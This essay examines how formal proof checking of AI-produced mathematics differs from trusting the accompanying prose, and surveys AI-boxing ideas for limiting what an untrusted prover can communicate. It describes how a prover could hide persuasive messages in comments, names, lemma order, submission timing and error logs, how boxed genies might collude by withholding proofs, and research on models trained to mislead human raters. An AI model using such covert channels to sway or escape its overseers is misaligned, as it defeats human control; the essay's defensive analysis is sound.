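Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain why it can be a mistake to trust a written proof because its Lean version has been checked. Their first example, from school algebra, is the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof, in which they factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals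 −1. They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and used it to produce a valid Lean proof.

ChatGPT had helped in a sense, since the theorem is true and now has a proof. But anyone who published the original argument with the words "formally verified in Lean" would be putting a real verification next to a false argument, perhaps without knowing it.

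Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. The manuscript contains a lemma about an equation with input F and solution N⁻¹F. It limits the size of the solution and its first *m* derivatives (rates of change) in terms of the input and its derivatives. Writing ‖F‖ₖ for the largest value that F or any of its first *k* derivatives reaches, the two versions are:

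```
Manuscript:  ‖N⁻¹F‖_m  ≤  C · ‖F‖_(m+4)
Lean:        ‖N⁻¹F‖_m  ≤  K · ‖F‖_(m+5)
```

C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires information about one more derivative of the input. Its proof also sums a different series. The manuscript also bounds the effect of pressure using one measure of the flow. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses an additional measure and reaches its bound by a different argument.

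The paper does not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The difference doesn't matter to readers who only need to know that the theorem is true, but anyone who uses the four-derivative estimate in their own work is relying on a line that Lean never checked, even though the manuscript came with a Lean certificate.

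Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can translate mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language. They rank problems by how many successive limits a computation would need to solve them. The halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve, has rank 1, while resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose has infinite rank. This result covers all possible texts, so a patient specialist can still settle what one particular lemma says, but it is a good reason not to expect the next model to make that specialist unnecessary.

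### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Only some came with Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results were formalised. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that about half the results were released without full verification. The two figures may count different things.

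The share a specialist finds can be even lower than 42 per cent. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an authority on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with number theory, his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven were relevant, and one of those had a Lean proof.

OpenAI said that some unformalised results could contain errors and promised to fix them quickly, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It would publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that the company described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries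 of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI also promised more Lean proofs, and better citations and exposition in future releases.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them. The error invalidated that manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. A faithful Lean version of the faulty argument would have failed at the wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

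Some press coverage overstated the backing for the release. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as "confirmed by" this panel, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel had not endorsed the findings. A reader who saw "confirmed" next to a mention of Lean would have had little reason to doubt that the panel had judged the mathematics correct.

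Later that month OpenAI made an advertised claim without either of the other two to support it. It announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory central to particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders can judge the claim only by the announcement and perhaps by what they remember of OpenAI's earlier theorems.

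### Experiments on explanation and persuasion

These cases show text and theorem coming apart, but not how readers respond. Psychologists and AI researchers have tested several parts of that question.

An explanation can make a false statement more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry et al., 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which 1,192 people made 20 judgements each. An AI system classified statements such as news headlines as true or false, sometimes deceptively, with or without an explanation. Deceptive classifications were more persuasive when the system explained them, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. However, participants found an explanation less credible when its reasons did not support its conclusion.

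The participants were judging headlines, and the false explanation supported a false verdict. With a verified theorem, the verdict is true and only the accompanying text is wrong. Readers could be more vulnerable to that text because everything they can check is correct. The damage could also be limited, because their most important belief is true.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than skilled people, including world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. This held even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective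 as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The AI system's advantage over the experts seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. Readers can't converse with a manuscript, so these results may not apply to it. But a manuscript can contain a lot of information, and few readers will check all of one that is 249 pages long.

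Neither experiment trained a system to win over the people judging it, but Wen and colleagues (2024) came close in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, usually through a second model that predicts their ratings. Wen and colleagues used it to train models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people accept wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers. Others wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

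Wen and colleagues used models that are now old, and developers have since moved much of the training for mathematics away from human ratings. Koren's *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from proofs that the Lean kernel had accepted, so it received no reward for pleasing a human evaluator. But the kernel can't score explanations, so a developer who wants to train a model to explain its proofs well still needs a person or another AI system to rate the explanations. AI raters have failings too. Koren cites a 2026 test in which some gave nearly perfect scores to plainly false derivations. In a 2025 test by Petrov and colleagues, the strongest model "proved" corrupted versions of theorems about 29 per cent of the time when asked to.

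Koren also compared three ways of getting Claude Opus 4.8 to work on a problem in economic theory. A single careful pass produced the most finished-looking text, which nobody had checked. Several AI agents working under a reviewer produced a text full of notes about unproved steps. Koren alone ran the comparison, on one problem, and he calls the mathematics in his draft unverified, so the comparison shows only that a more polished text can be less thoroughly checked.

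Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, studied the prestige of mathematics by asking 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. To one abstract he had added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Overall, people rated an abstract more highly when it had the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine showed no such effect.

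An author's name can influence even specialists. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2009) showed students and research mathematicians arguments with or without an eminent author's name. One was an informal argument that a million sevens in a row probably occur somewhere in the digits of π. In some conditions, both groups found an argument more persuasive with the name attached. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos concluded that authority matters only when readers are already unsure about the argument. A famous name might therefore make a compressed step on page 95 of a manuscript much more persuasive, because readers may be unsure about that step.

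None of these experiments told readers that a machine had verified a theorem and then measured how much they believed the accompanying text. The studies by Eriksson and by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos come closest, because each added a mark of quality unrelated to the content. Their results suggest that a "formally verified" label would most influence readers outside mathematics and experts facing a step they cannot judge. This prediction could be wrong, for instance because Lean users may know well enough what the label covers.

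Researchers could use the false factorisation from Bastounis and colleagues to test whether a verification label makes readers less likely to notice an error in the accompanying proof. One group would see the theorem with the wrong proof, a second would also see a true statement that Lean had verified the theorem, and a third would see the same statement followed by "Lean did not check the explanation below." Researchers would then count how many people in each group noticed the error. If the label lowered that number and the warning restored it, the warning would be a simple remedy. The test would need a second part with harder arguments, since anyone who tries *x* = 0 will find this mistake in seconds.

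### What expert readers catch

Mathematicians have long dealt with persuasive prose by criticising it in public, and the record from 2026 gives some grounds for confidence in that approach. In February OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions for AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Scientific American, specialists began to question some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers, and OpenAI later reassessed an attempt it had first thought likely to be correct. In August experts found the missing history behind two of the ten results within days. In October the faulty sign was found after about a day, though accounts differ on who found it. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti reports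 OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems.

The prose helped them. Miller could recognise his argument in the sphere-packing chapter because the manuscript set it out in terms he knew. Fournier-Facio and other mathematicians studied the non-sofic construction and used it to build new examples, which is a thorough test of an idea and the reason for publishing it. The reviewer of Chapter 8 could say which steps were too compressed because the manuscript gave them in prose. If OpenAI had released only the Lean files, far fewer people could have done any of this, and the false claim about a decade without progress would have been harder to refute.

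Still, these successes mostly involved ten prominent results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October manuscripts to prove correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Finding the right manuscript also takes work. The list of abstracts runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, of the University of Connecticut, called it overwhelming.

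Experts can also find the writing hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, said that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. He presumably read them because OpenAI had published them and its earlier theorems had held up.

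That reputation draws experts to the manuscripts, which is how errors are found, but it may also lead less expert readers to accept a page that nobody has checked. Townsend's proposal to announce the Lean-verified manuscripts first would direct both kinds of reader to theorems they can rely on, though it would not show whether the explanations were right.

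## Cutting the output down to what the machine checked

Even if OpenAI had announced its verified theorems first, each would still have come with an explanation that Lean had not checked. A stricter precaution is stripping, or removing everything from an output that the checker did not confirm or does not need. Each further cut leaves the prover less room for a message, but it also removes some of what an honest prover could have told the reader.

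In an invented example, a prover delivers a 50,000-character manuscript and a Lean file. The file contains a 2,000-character comment, 40 names the prover chose, and 20 lemmas that do not depend on one another. A trusted person wrote the main theorem in advance, and comparator stops the prover from altering it.

Counting the choices a prover can make without changing the verdict shows how much information it could pass to readers through those choices. A choice among N equally acceptable options can carry log₂ N bits. For example, picking one word from a list of 2,048 carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048.

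### Removing the prose, the comments and the names

The manuscript is the first thing to cut. An ordinary keyboard has 95 characters, so each typed character can carry about 6.6 bits, and 50,000 characters could carry up to 328,000 bits. Text that has to pass for normal English carries much less, perhaps one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before them. That is still far more than a prover needs to make a false claim openly.

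The comment can carry about 13,000 bits, and deleting it can't affect the proof. If it is a documentation comment, the stripping program also has to clear it from Lean's side table. The program should also replace the file's name, since an operator could take `plant_is_safe.lean` as a claim that the plant is safe.

That leaves the 40 names. If the prover took each one from the list of 2,048 words, together they carry 440 bits, and someone reading down the page could find a forty-word message in them. Even one theorem has room for a short one:

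```lean
theorem operators_may_leave (night_shift : Nat)
    (nobody_needed : night_shift ≤ 50) :
    2 * night_shift ≤ 100 := by
  omega
```

A stripping program would replace the chosen names with numbered ones:

```lean
theorem t1 (x1 : Nat) (x2 : x1 ≤ 50) : 2 * x1 ≤ 100 := by
  omega
```

The names `night_shift` and `nobody_needed` are bound names, which have meaning only inside the formula that introduces them. "For every x, x equals x" and "for every y, y equals y" are the same statement. Logicians call formulas that differ only in their bound names alpha-equivalent. Lean writes proofs and statements in the same core language, so two proofs that differ only in bound names are also the same proof.

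Lean's core language does without bound names altogether. It uses de Bruijn indices, numbers that count how many other variables the formula has introduced since the one it refers to. The statement above looks roughly like this:

```
∀ (_ : Nat), ∀ (_ : #0 ≤ 50), 2 * #1 ≤ 100
```

Both `#0` and `#1` refer to the same whole number. The index goes up by one because the condition, which also counts as a variable, comes in between. Few people would want to read a long theorem in this form, so Lean keeps the original names next to the indices as display hints. The stripping program has to overwrite these hints, or `night_shift` will reappear when someone prints the theorem.

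The kernel uses the names of theorems and definitions as labels, so the program has to replace `operators_may_leave` with `t1` everywhere it occurs. It must not change names that come from a trusted library or from the person who wrote the main theorem.

Renaming doesn't remove text or whole numbers stored as data, which Lean's core language allows. A prover could put "The plant can run unsupervised" into a definition that the proof mentions but doesn't need. A thousand-digit number could carry more than 3,300 bits in the same way. The simplest defence is to reject any proof that contains text or very long numbers, although this would also rule out some legitimate proofs that need them.

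The kernel should check the file again after stripping. If the stripping program has damaged the proof, the kernel will reject it, so a mistake in that program could leave a message in place but could not produce a false theorem.

Numbered names make the output harder to read when the prover has also written definitions that people need to understand. In the earlier drug example, `ApprovedDose d` would become something like `d1 x1`. That gives readers no idea, true or false, of what the definition means, so they have to read the definition itself. They can then choose their own name for it. This is reasonable for a few definitions but very slow for hundreds.

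### What remains in the proof

Keeping only the proof term removes the script, including its layout, its choice of tactics and any special notation. The order of the lemmas remains, though. Twenty independent lemmas can appear in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so their order can carry about 61 bits of information.

David Dalrymple (davidad), who has directed a research programme on safe AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, suggests sorting as a remedy for this kind of freedom. A program puts the lemmas into an order that depends only on their content. It must number them after sorting, or the numbers would preserve the prover's original order.

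Sorting doesn't remove the choice between different proofs. If each of the 20 lemmas has two equally good proofs, the prover can encode another 20 bits by choosing between them. It can also add steps that prove nothing useful, and a long proof has room for many of them. Nobody knows exactly how many bits a large proof could carry, but thousands seems plausible.

davidad considers the easiest case to be one where the answer is provably unique, because that leaves no room for a hidden message. A proof would be unique if the owner demanded the shortest one and, among equally short ones, the first in alphabetical order. The hard part is checking that a proof is the shortest. A commenter under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* pointed out that anyone with a proof could try every shorter string of symbols, since there are only finitely many. But even with an alphabet of two symbols, a proof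 70 symbols long would require about 10²¹ trials, and real proofs are much longer.

For many purposes, people don't need the proof once the kernel has accepted it. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance, so later theorems can use the result but can't depend on which proof the prover supplied. However, anyone who never receives the proof can't rerun the checker and has to trust whoever ran it.

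| What people receive | Room left for a message | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript and complete file | About 342,000 bits | Anyone who reads English |
| Complete file | About 13,600 bits | Anyone who opens the file |
| File without comments | 501 bits | Anyone who reads the names |
| File with numbered names | 61 bits | Someone who knows the code |
| Proof terms, with lemmas sorted | Only the choice of proof | Someone who knows the code or studies the proof |
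| Verdict only | 1 bit | Anyone who acts on the verdict |

The first four figures leave out the layout of the script and the choice of proof, both of which are hard to count.

### Capacity and influence

These figures measure capacity, the length of the longest message that would fit. Influence also depends on whether anyone receives the message and acts on it. A tired operator can understand "The plant can run unsupervised" without knowing a code, but could look at 20 lemmas all day without suspecting that their order meant anything.

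A message hidden in the order of the lemmas can influence only a reader who decodes it. That reader could be an accomplice or, more plausibly, another copy of the same AI system, which might arrive at the same encoding without prior agreement. If only people will read the file, stripping out the prose, comments and names removes nearly all of the prover's influence over them. The later steps matter more when other AI systems review the proof or learn from it.

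davidad describes a similar danger in engineering. A malicious AI system could design a machine, prove that the design meets every safety requirement, and encode a harmful message in details that the requirements leave open. He expected that suitable training could make this unlikely and hoped to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025.

### Releasing only a verdict

With a one-bit output, people learn only whether a valid proof arrived. Christiano's second filter for the genie worked this way. The 2022 post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes a version for theorems. A person writes the theorem, and an AI system sends its proof to a checker. The checker reports only whether the proof was valid and discards the proof.

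The 2022 post extends the idea to every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if given the right certificate. For example, the certificate for "Is there a delivery route through these fifty towns shorter than 900 kilometres?" is the route itself. People still can't safely look at the certificate, because there may be several valid ones and the AI system could choose among them.

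Assuming as before that the checker makes no mistakes, a "yes" is reliable, but a "no" may only mean that the AI system failed to find a proof or withheld one. The system therefore has little control over the output. It can't get a "yes" without finding a proof, and if it finds one, it can only choose between "yes" and "no".

The check matters as much as the shortness of the answer. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who looks for flaws. Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies is better. The answer is one bit long, but nothing constrains it, so a hostile AI could name the policy that suits it. Alice then proposes that the AI use the standard axioms of set theory to prove theorems chosen in advance. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees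 that this might work.

He then complains that it is useless. His research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rarely knows exactly which theorem it wants to prove, and most of its work is thinking up theorems. He guesses that the device would advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but his own by perhaps a week or a month.

Bob is right about research of that kind, but engineers often do know what they want to prove. If people have designed a plant controller and written a formal statement of what "safe" requires, a bare "yes" may be all they need from the prover. But a one-bit answer isn't enough if they want the AI system to design the controller. A commenter on the 2022 post made a similar point about nanotechnology. A "yes" would show only that a design meeting the specification exists, and finding it could still be extremely hard.

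### Timing, logs and other leaks

A one-bit answer can carry more than one bit if the prover controls when it appears. Suppose the checker reports as soon as it receives a valid proof, and the prover has ten minutes. The prover could find its proof in the first second and then choose when to submit it. Choosing among 600 seconds carries about 9 bits, or about 19 if a log records the time to the millisecond.

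Christiano dealt with this by having the filter accept messages only during the first ten minutes and always report after exactly ten minutes. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* uses an equivalent rule, in which missing the deadline counts as failure and the system outputs nothing before then, even if it already has a valid proof.

Failure messages also need to be restricted. If the screen can show only "valid", "invalid" or "out of time", the prover can choose among three outcomes, so it can convey about 1.6 bits. Ordinary error messages let it convey much more because they quote the faulty part of the file. A prover could submit a broken proof that refers to an undefined theorem named "The plant can run unsupervised", and Lean's error message would repeat that sentence to whoever was investigating the failure. A Lean file can also print its own text while Lean processes it, and that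 text may end up in a log.

A prover can also send information through the numbers in a log. If the log gives the length of the proof, a prover that can pad its file to any length up to a million characters can send about 20 bits. If the log gives the number of rejected submissions, a prover that may fail up to a thousand times before succeeding can send about 10 bits. Allowing only one submission per question and deleting it unread would close both channels.

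This makes the system harder to maintain. When it answers "no", its operators will want to know whether the prover failed or the computer ran out of memory. They could let a trusted program record a few fixed error codes and count those codes as part of the output, but they would still have to leave the failed file unopened.

A sufficiently capable AI might also use the physical effects of computing. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano mentions heat and electromagnetic radiation, and says it is hard to know what a superintelligence could do with them. Lysandre Terrisse's *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) gives a wartime example of such a leak. The US Army and Navy encrypted messages with a Bell Telephone machine, the 131-B2, which used one-time pads, a method mathematically proven to have perfect secrecy. In 1943 a researcher noticed by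 chance that an oscilloscope across the laboratory spiked whenever the machine worked, and that the spikes revealed the original message. The proof was correct, but it covered only the code, not the radio waves the machine gave off.

Christiano's remedy was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while the program and its data stay encrypted. The AI would run encrypted, and its owner would decrypt only a single bit, the result of the check. If the encryption holds, nothing else that happens in the computer reveals anything about the AI's thinking. *FHE can't save us*, a post from 2024, estimates that this would multiply the computation needed by between a thousand and a million. Terrisse, who was planning to build such a box, put the chance that a superintelligence would find a flaw in it at about 95 per cent, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved it.

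These physical leaks are a remote concern for today's theorem provers. An operator is far more likely to read a message in an error log than to decode one from a processor's temperature, and deleting the log has almost no downside.

### Recovering a proof one question at a time

Christiano also wanted a way to get the proof itself without letting the genie choose it. Using a new genie for each question, the genie's owner asks whether there is a proof one binary digit long, then two, and so on until a genie finds one. The owner then asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continues digit by digit. This takes about two questions per digit. If every genie finds a proof whenever it can, the answers give the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs they can find, so no genie chooses which proof the owner gets.

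He later withdrew the scheme, crediting remarks by Wei Dai and a commenter called cousin_it. The objection in the comments is that a genie can produce a "no" by withholding a proof. All the genies could independently settle on the same target, such as the first proof that contains a harmful message to humanity, and withhold every proof that didn't lead to it. The owner would then assemble the harmful proof one digit at a time.

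Christiano had assumed that each genie cared more about its own release than about anything the others could achieve. Commenters replied that this might not hold, for example if a genie expected that a takeover of the world would later undo its punishment. He conceded that he could not prove how the genies would behave, and eventually added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

The weak point is the unverified "no", and *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests a way to verify it. In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted computer sends a series of partly random questions to a powerful but untrusted prover. Complexity theorists have shown that this method can confirm the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. One such problem is determining whether any proof of a given length begins with 0. In principle,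 an owner could demand the first of the shortest proofs and confirm that the prover had supplied it. The post leaves open how much extra work this would take, and the prover could still refuse to take part.

### Limits between one bit and a full answer

*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which davidad published in 2023, is still the basis for the list of problems in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025). Its twelfth problem is that an unsafe superintelligence in a box might get out through steganography (hidden messages) or spearphishing (deceptive messages tailored to one person). The first remedy is to limit and penalise the complexity of the plans that people take out of the box, so that the plans have no room for "extra superintelligence-sized messages," though davidad does not propose a one-bit output.

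A limit of that size would stop an AI from smuggling out a copy of itself, which would take many billions of bits. It would not stop a thirty-character sentence, and a spearphishing message can be short. To protect people from persuasion, davidad relies on a different part of his plan. When a commenter asked how people could protect themselves from persuasive AI arguments, he answered that the only argument the system would accept from the superintelligence is a demonstration that its proposed plan meets a formal specification. People would decide what they wanted while writing the specification, with help from AI systems no more intelligent than humans.

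Because davidad wants plans that do something, such as supplying clean water, he can't limit the output to one bit. A plan has to leave the box before anyone can use it. In later comments he suggests several ways to reduce the room for messages in such an answer. If sorting isn't enough, users could query the hidden solution without seeing it, and the system would allow only questions whose answers don't depend on irrelevant details. If many different solutions remain, someone could calculate an upper limit on their number, which would also limit how much information the choice among them can carry. He thinks "maybe 2 bits per day" might be acceptable.

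Even that limit would be too low for many real problems. For these, he hoped to train the system to choose more or less at random among correct solutions, and to calculate how much information any remaining bias could carry. He had not worked out the details, and he gave his whole approach about a 30 per cent chance of being ready in time.

### How short can a persuasive message be?

A limit on bits is useful only if there is some length below which a message can't do much harm, and people disagree about what that length is. A commenter on Terrisse's post suggested that 2¹⁶ bits might be too few to persuade someone to release an AI, but admitted that they might be enough. At eight bits per character, this is 8,192 characters, or a letter of about three pages. Terrisse thought that was easily enough to convince someone, and that even 256 bits would be too many if people examined them closely.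 He would not approve of running a superintelligence even with no output.

Neither of them offered evidence, but 256 bits is enough for a short message. It can hold 32 characters, and "The plant can run unsupervised." takes 31. At davidad's two bits per day, a prover could send that sentence in about four months if it kept track of its progress and someone collected the bits.

The best evidence that a limit helps comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which coached experts could tie with the AI system once its speed and message length were capped. Those messages were still many times longer than 256 bits, so the experiments support limiting output in general but can't establish a safe length.

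There may be no single safe length, because the effect of a short message depends on what its reader already believes. Thirty-two characters are unlikely to convince an engineer who expects a trick, but could easily mislead an operator who is waiting for permission to go home. A researcher could test this by giving people a decision to make, letting an AI system send them 1, 32, 256 or 8,192 characters, and measuring how often it changed their minds. The experiment should include people who know that the sender may be hostile, since the boxes are meant for that situation.

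A single bit can also mislead. If the operator believes the theorem covers the whole plant, the word "valid" on an otherwise empty screen has the same effect the comment would have had. The prover didn't cause that misunderstanding, and stripping its output can't correct it. Before the prover starts, the person who wrote the theorem has to tell the operator what the answer will mean.

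## Verified results that are dangerous to read, and proving them without showing them

Stripping an output down to what the checker needs protects readers from a false comment or a misleading name. It doesn't help when a result is both true and dangerous, because the checker may need the dangerous part.

Suppose an AI system proves that a bank's website will reveal customers' passwords to strangers, and its proof contains a message that makes the website do so. A stripping program can delete the comments and renumber the lemmas, but it has to keep the message, because the proof fails without it. Anyone who opens the stripped file can send that message to the bank.

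### Where the danger can be

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the risks of spreading true information but doesn't try to determine how common or serious each kind is. Only a few kinds matter for proofs. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to potent information that is already public. Any of these can lead to an enemy hazard, in which an adversary learns something that makes them more dangerous.

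A verified result can be dangerous to read because of its formal statement, its certificate or its explanation. The table shows this for a flaw in a program and for the factors of a large number that protects somebody's messages.

| Part of the result | Software flaw | Factors of a large number |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "This program leaks passwords" tells attackers where to look | "This number is composite" tells them nothing new |
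| Certificate | An input that triggers the leak, ready to use | The factors, which break the key |
| Explanation | How the mistake arose, which may help find it in other programs | How someone found the factors, which may break other keys |

In both examples the certificate is a data hazard and the explanation is an idea hazard. The statement about the program is an attention hazard, because attackers could already have studied the program but now know it is worth their time.

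The wording of a theorem can determine whether dangerous information appears in the statement or only in the proof. The factors of 91 can stay in the proof if the theorem is "91 is composite", but the theorem "91 = 7 × 13" reveals them even if the proof is hidden. Anyone who wants to keep a certificate secret therefore has to prove a theorem that states only that one exists.

### Proving that something exists without producing it

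RSA, a widely used encryption method, gives each user a public key that contains a very large number, made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key and read the user's messages. Everybody knows that the number is composite, so stating it is harmless. But the most obvious way to prove it is to give the two primes, which breaks the key.

Here is that proof in Lean for the number 91:

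```lean
theorem composite_91 : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 91 :=
  ⟨7, 13, by decide⟩
```

In words, there are two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 91. A stripping program could rename the theorem and the letters `a` and `b`, but it would have to leave 7 and 13 in place. The earlier rule against very long numbers would block the factors of a real key, but only by rejecting the whole proof.

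Fermat's little theorem provides a safer proof. For any odd prime *p*, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave 1, but it leaves 64. (Dividing 2¹², or 4,096, by 91 leaves 1, so 2⁸⁴ also leaves 1, and the remaining factor of 2⁶ is 64.) This shows that 91 is composite without using its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can do the same calculation for a 600-digit number in a moment, but nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of that size on an ordinary computer.

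A counting argument can sometimes prove that software has a flaw without giving an input that exploits it. Imagine a login program that turns each password into a four-digit code and admits anyone whose password produces the right code. There are 10,000 codes, so at least two of any 10,001 passwords share one, and either password opens an account that uses the other. The proof contains no working password, so it avoids the data hazard. It still poses an idea hazard, because an attacker who reads it can work out that about 30,000 random guesses would open a given account 95 per cent of the time if the codes are evenly spread.

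Few flaws can be proved by a counting argument, so an analyst usually has to prove a flaw exists by producing an input that triggers it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates. If the analyst publishes the flaw, attackers can use it against the program's users. If the analyst tells only the vendor, the vendor may ignore it, leaving users at risk without their knowledge.

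### A zero-knowledge proof, step by step

The analyst could avoid this dilemma with a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a verifier that they have a working input and reveal nothing else about it.

In the standard example, the task is to colour each region of a map red, green or blue so that regions with a common border have different colours. The prover wants to convince the verifier that it knows a valid colouring without revealing the colouring. In this invented map, a central region borders four others, North, East, South and West, and each of these also borders the next one round, making eight borders in total. In the prover's colouring, the centre is red, North and South are green, and East and West are blue.

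One round goes like this:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, which it can do in six ways. Suppose that red becomes blue, green becomes red and blue becomes green.
2. The prover writes each region's new colour on a slip of paper, seals it in an envelope marked with the region's name, and puts all five envelopes on the table.
3. The verifier picks one of the eight borders at random, say the one between the centre and North.
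4. The prover opens those two envelopes. The centre is blue and North is red. These differ, so the prover passes.
5. They destroy all five slips and start again with a new shuffle.

A prover without a valid colouring has to leave at least one bad border and seal the envelopes before it learns which border the verifier will pick. It therefore survives a round with probability at most 7/8, and 100 rounds with probability at most (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 630,000.

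The verifier learns nothing about the colouring. Each round reveals two different colours, and the shuffle makes every such pair equally likely, so the verifier could have produced the same result alone by picking two different colours at random. Without a new shuffle each round, the verifier could combine the answers from several rounds and work out the whole colouring.

For the same reason, a recording of the session wouldn't convince anyone else. The verifier could have staged it alone, or agreed with the prover in advance which borders to pick.

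Anyone could colour this map in a minute. The method is useful for maps so large that only the prover can find a valid colouring, but it is also slower for them. If a map has 1,000 borders and the prover's colouring fails at only one, the verifier needs about 14,000 rounds to bring the chance of missing the error below one in a million.

On a computer, cryptographic commitments replace the envelopes. A commitment locks a piece of data so that the receiver can't read it yet and the sender can't change it. The guarantee therefore depends on how hard the commitment is to break.

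### From maps to theorems

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) shows that the colouring method works for every problem in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer can be checked quickly with a certificate. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Manuel Blum, 1986) applies the idea to theorems using a different puzzle, in which the prover knows a round trip that visits every point in a network once.

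The argument for theorems has four steps:

1. Choose a theorem and a maximum length for its proof, such as a million characters.
2. The question "Does this theorem have a formal proof within the limit?" belongs to NP, because a computer can check a proposed proof.
3. Map colouring is NP-complete. This means that a computer can turn any question in NP into a map that has a valid colouring exactly when the answer is "yes". It can also turn a certificate for the "yes" into such a colouring.
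4. The prover and the verifier turn the theorem into the same map. The prover turns its secret proof into a colouring of that map, and they play the envelope game.

The length limit fixes the size of the map. Without it, the map would be infinite, because it would have to allow for proofs of every possible length. For Lean, the limit should also cover the kernel's running time, because even a short proof can take an extremely long time to check. The verifier learns that some proof fits within the limit, so a prover who wants to hide the proof's true length can set the limit well above it.

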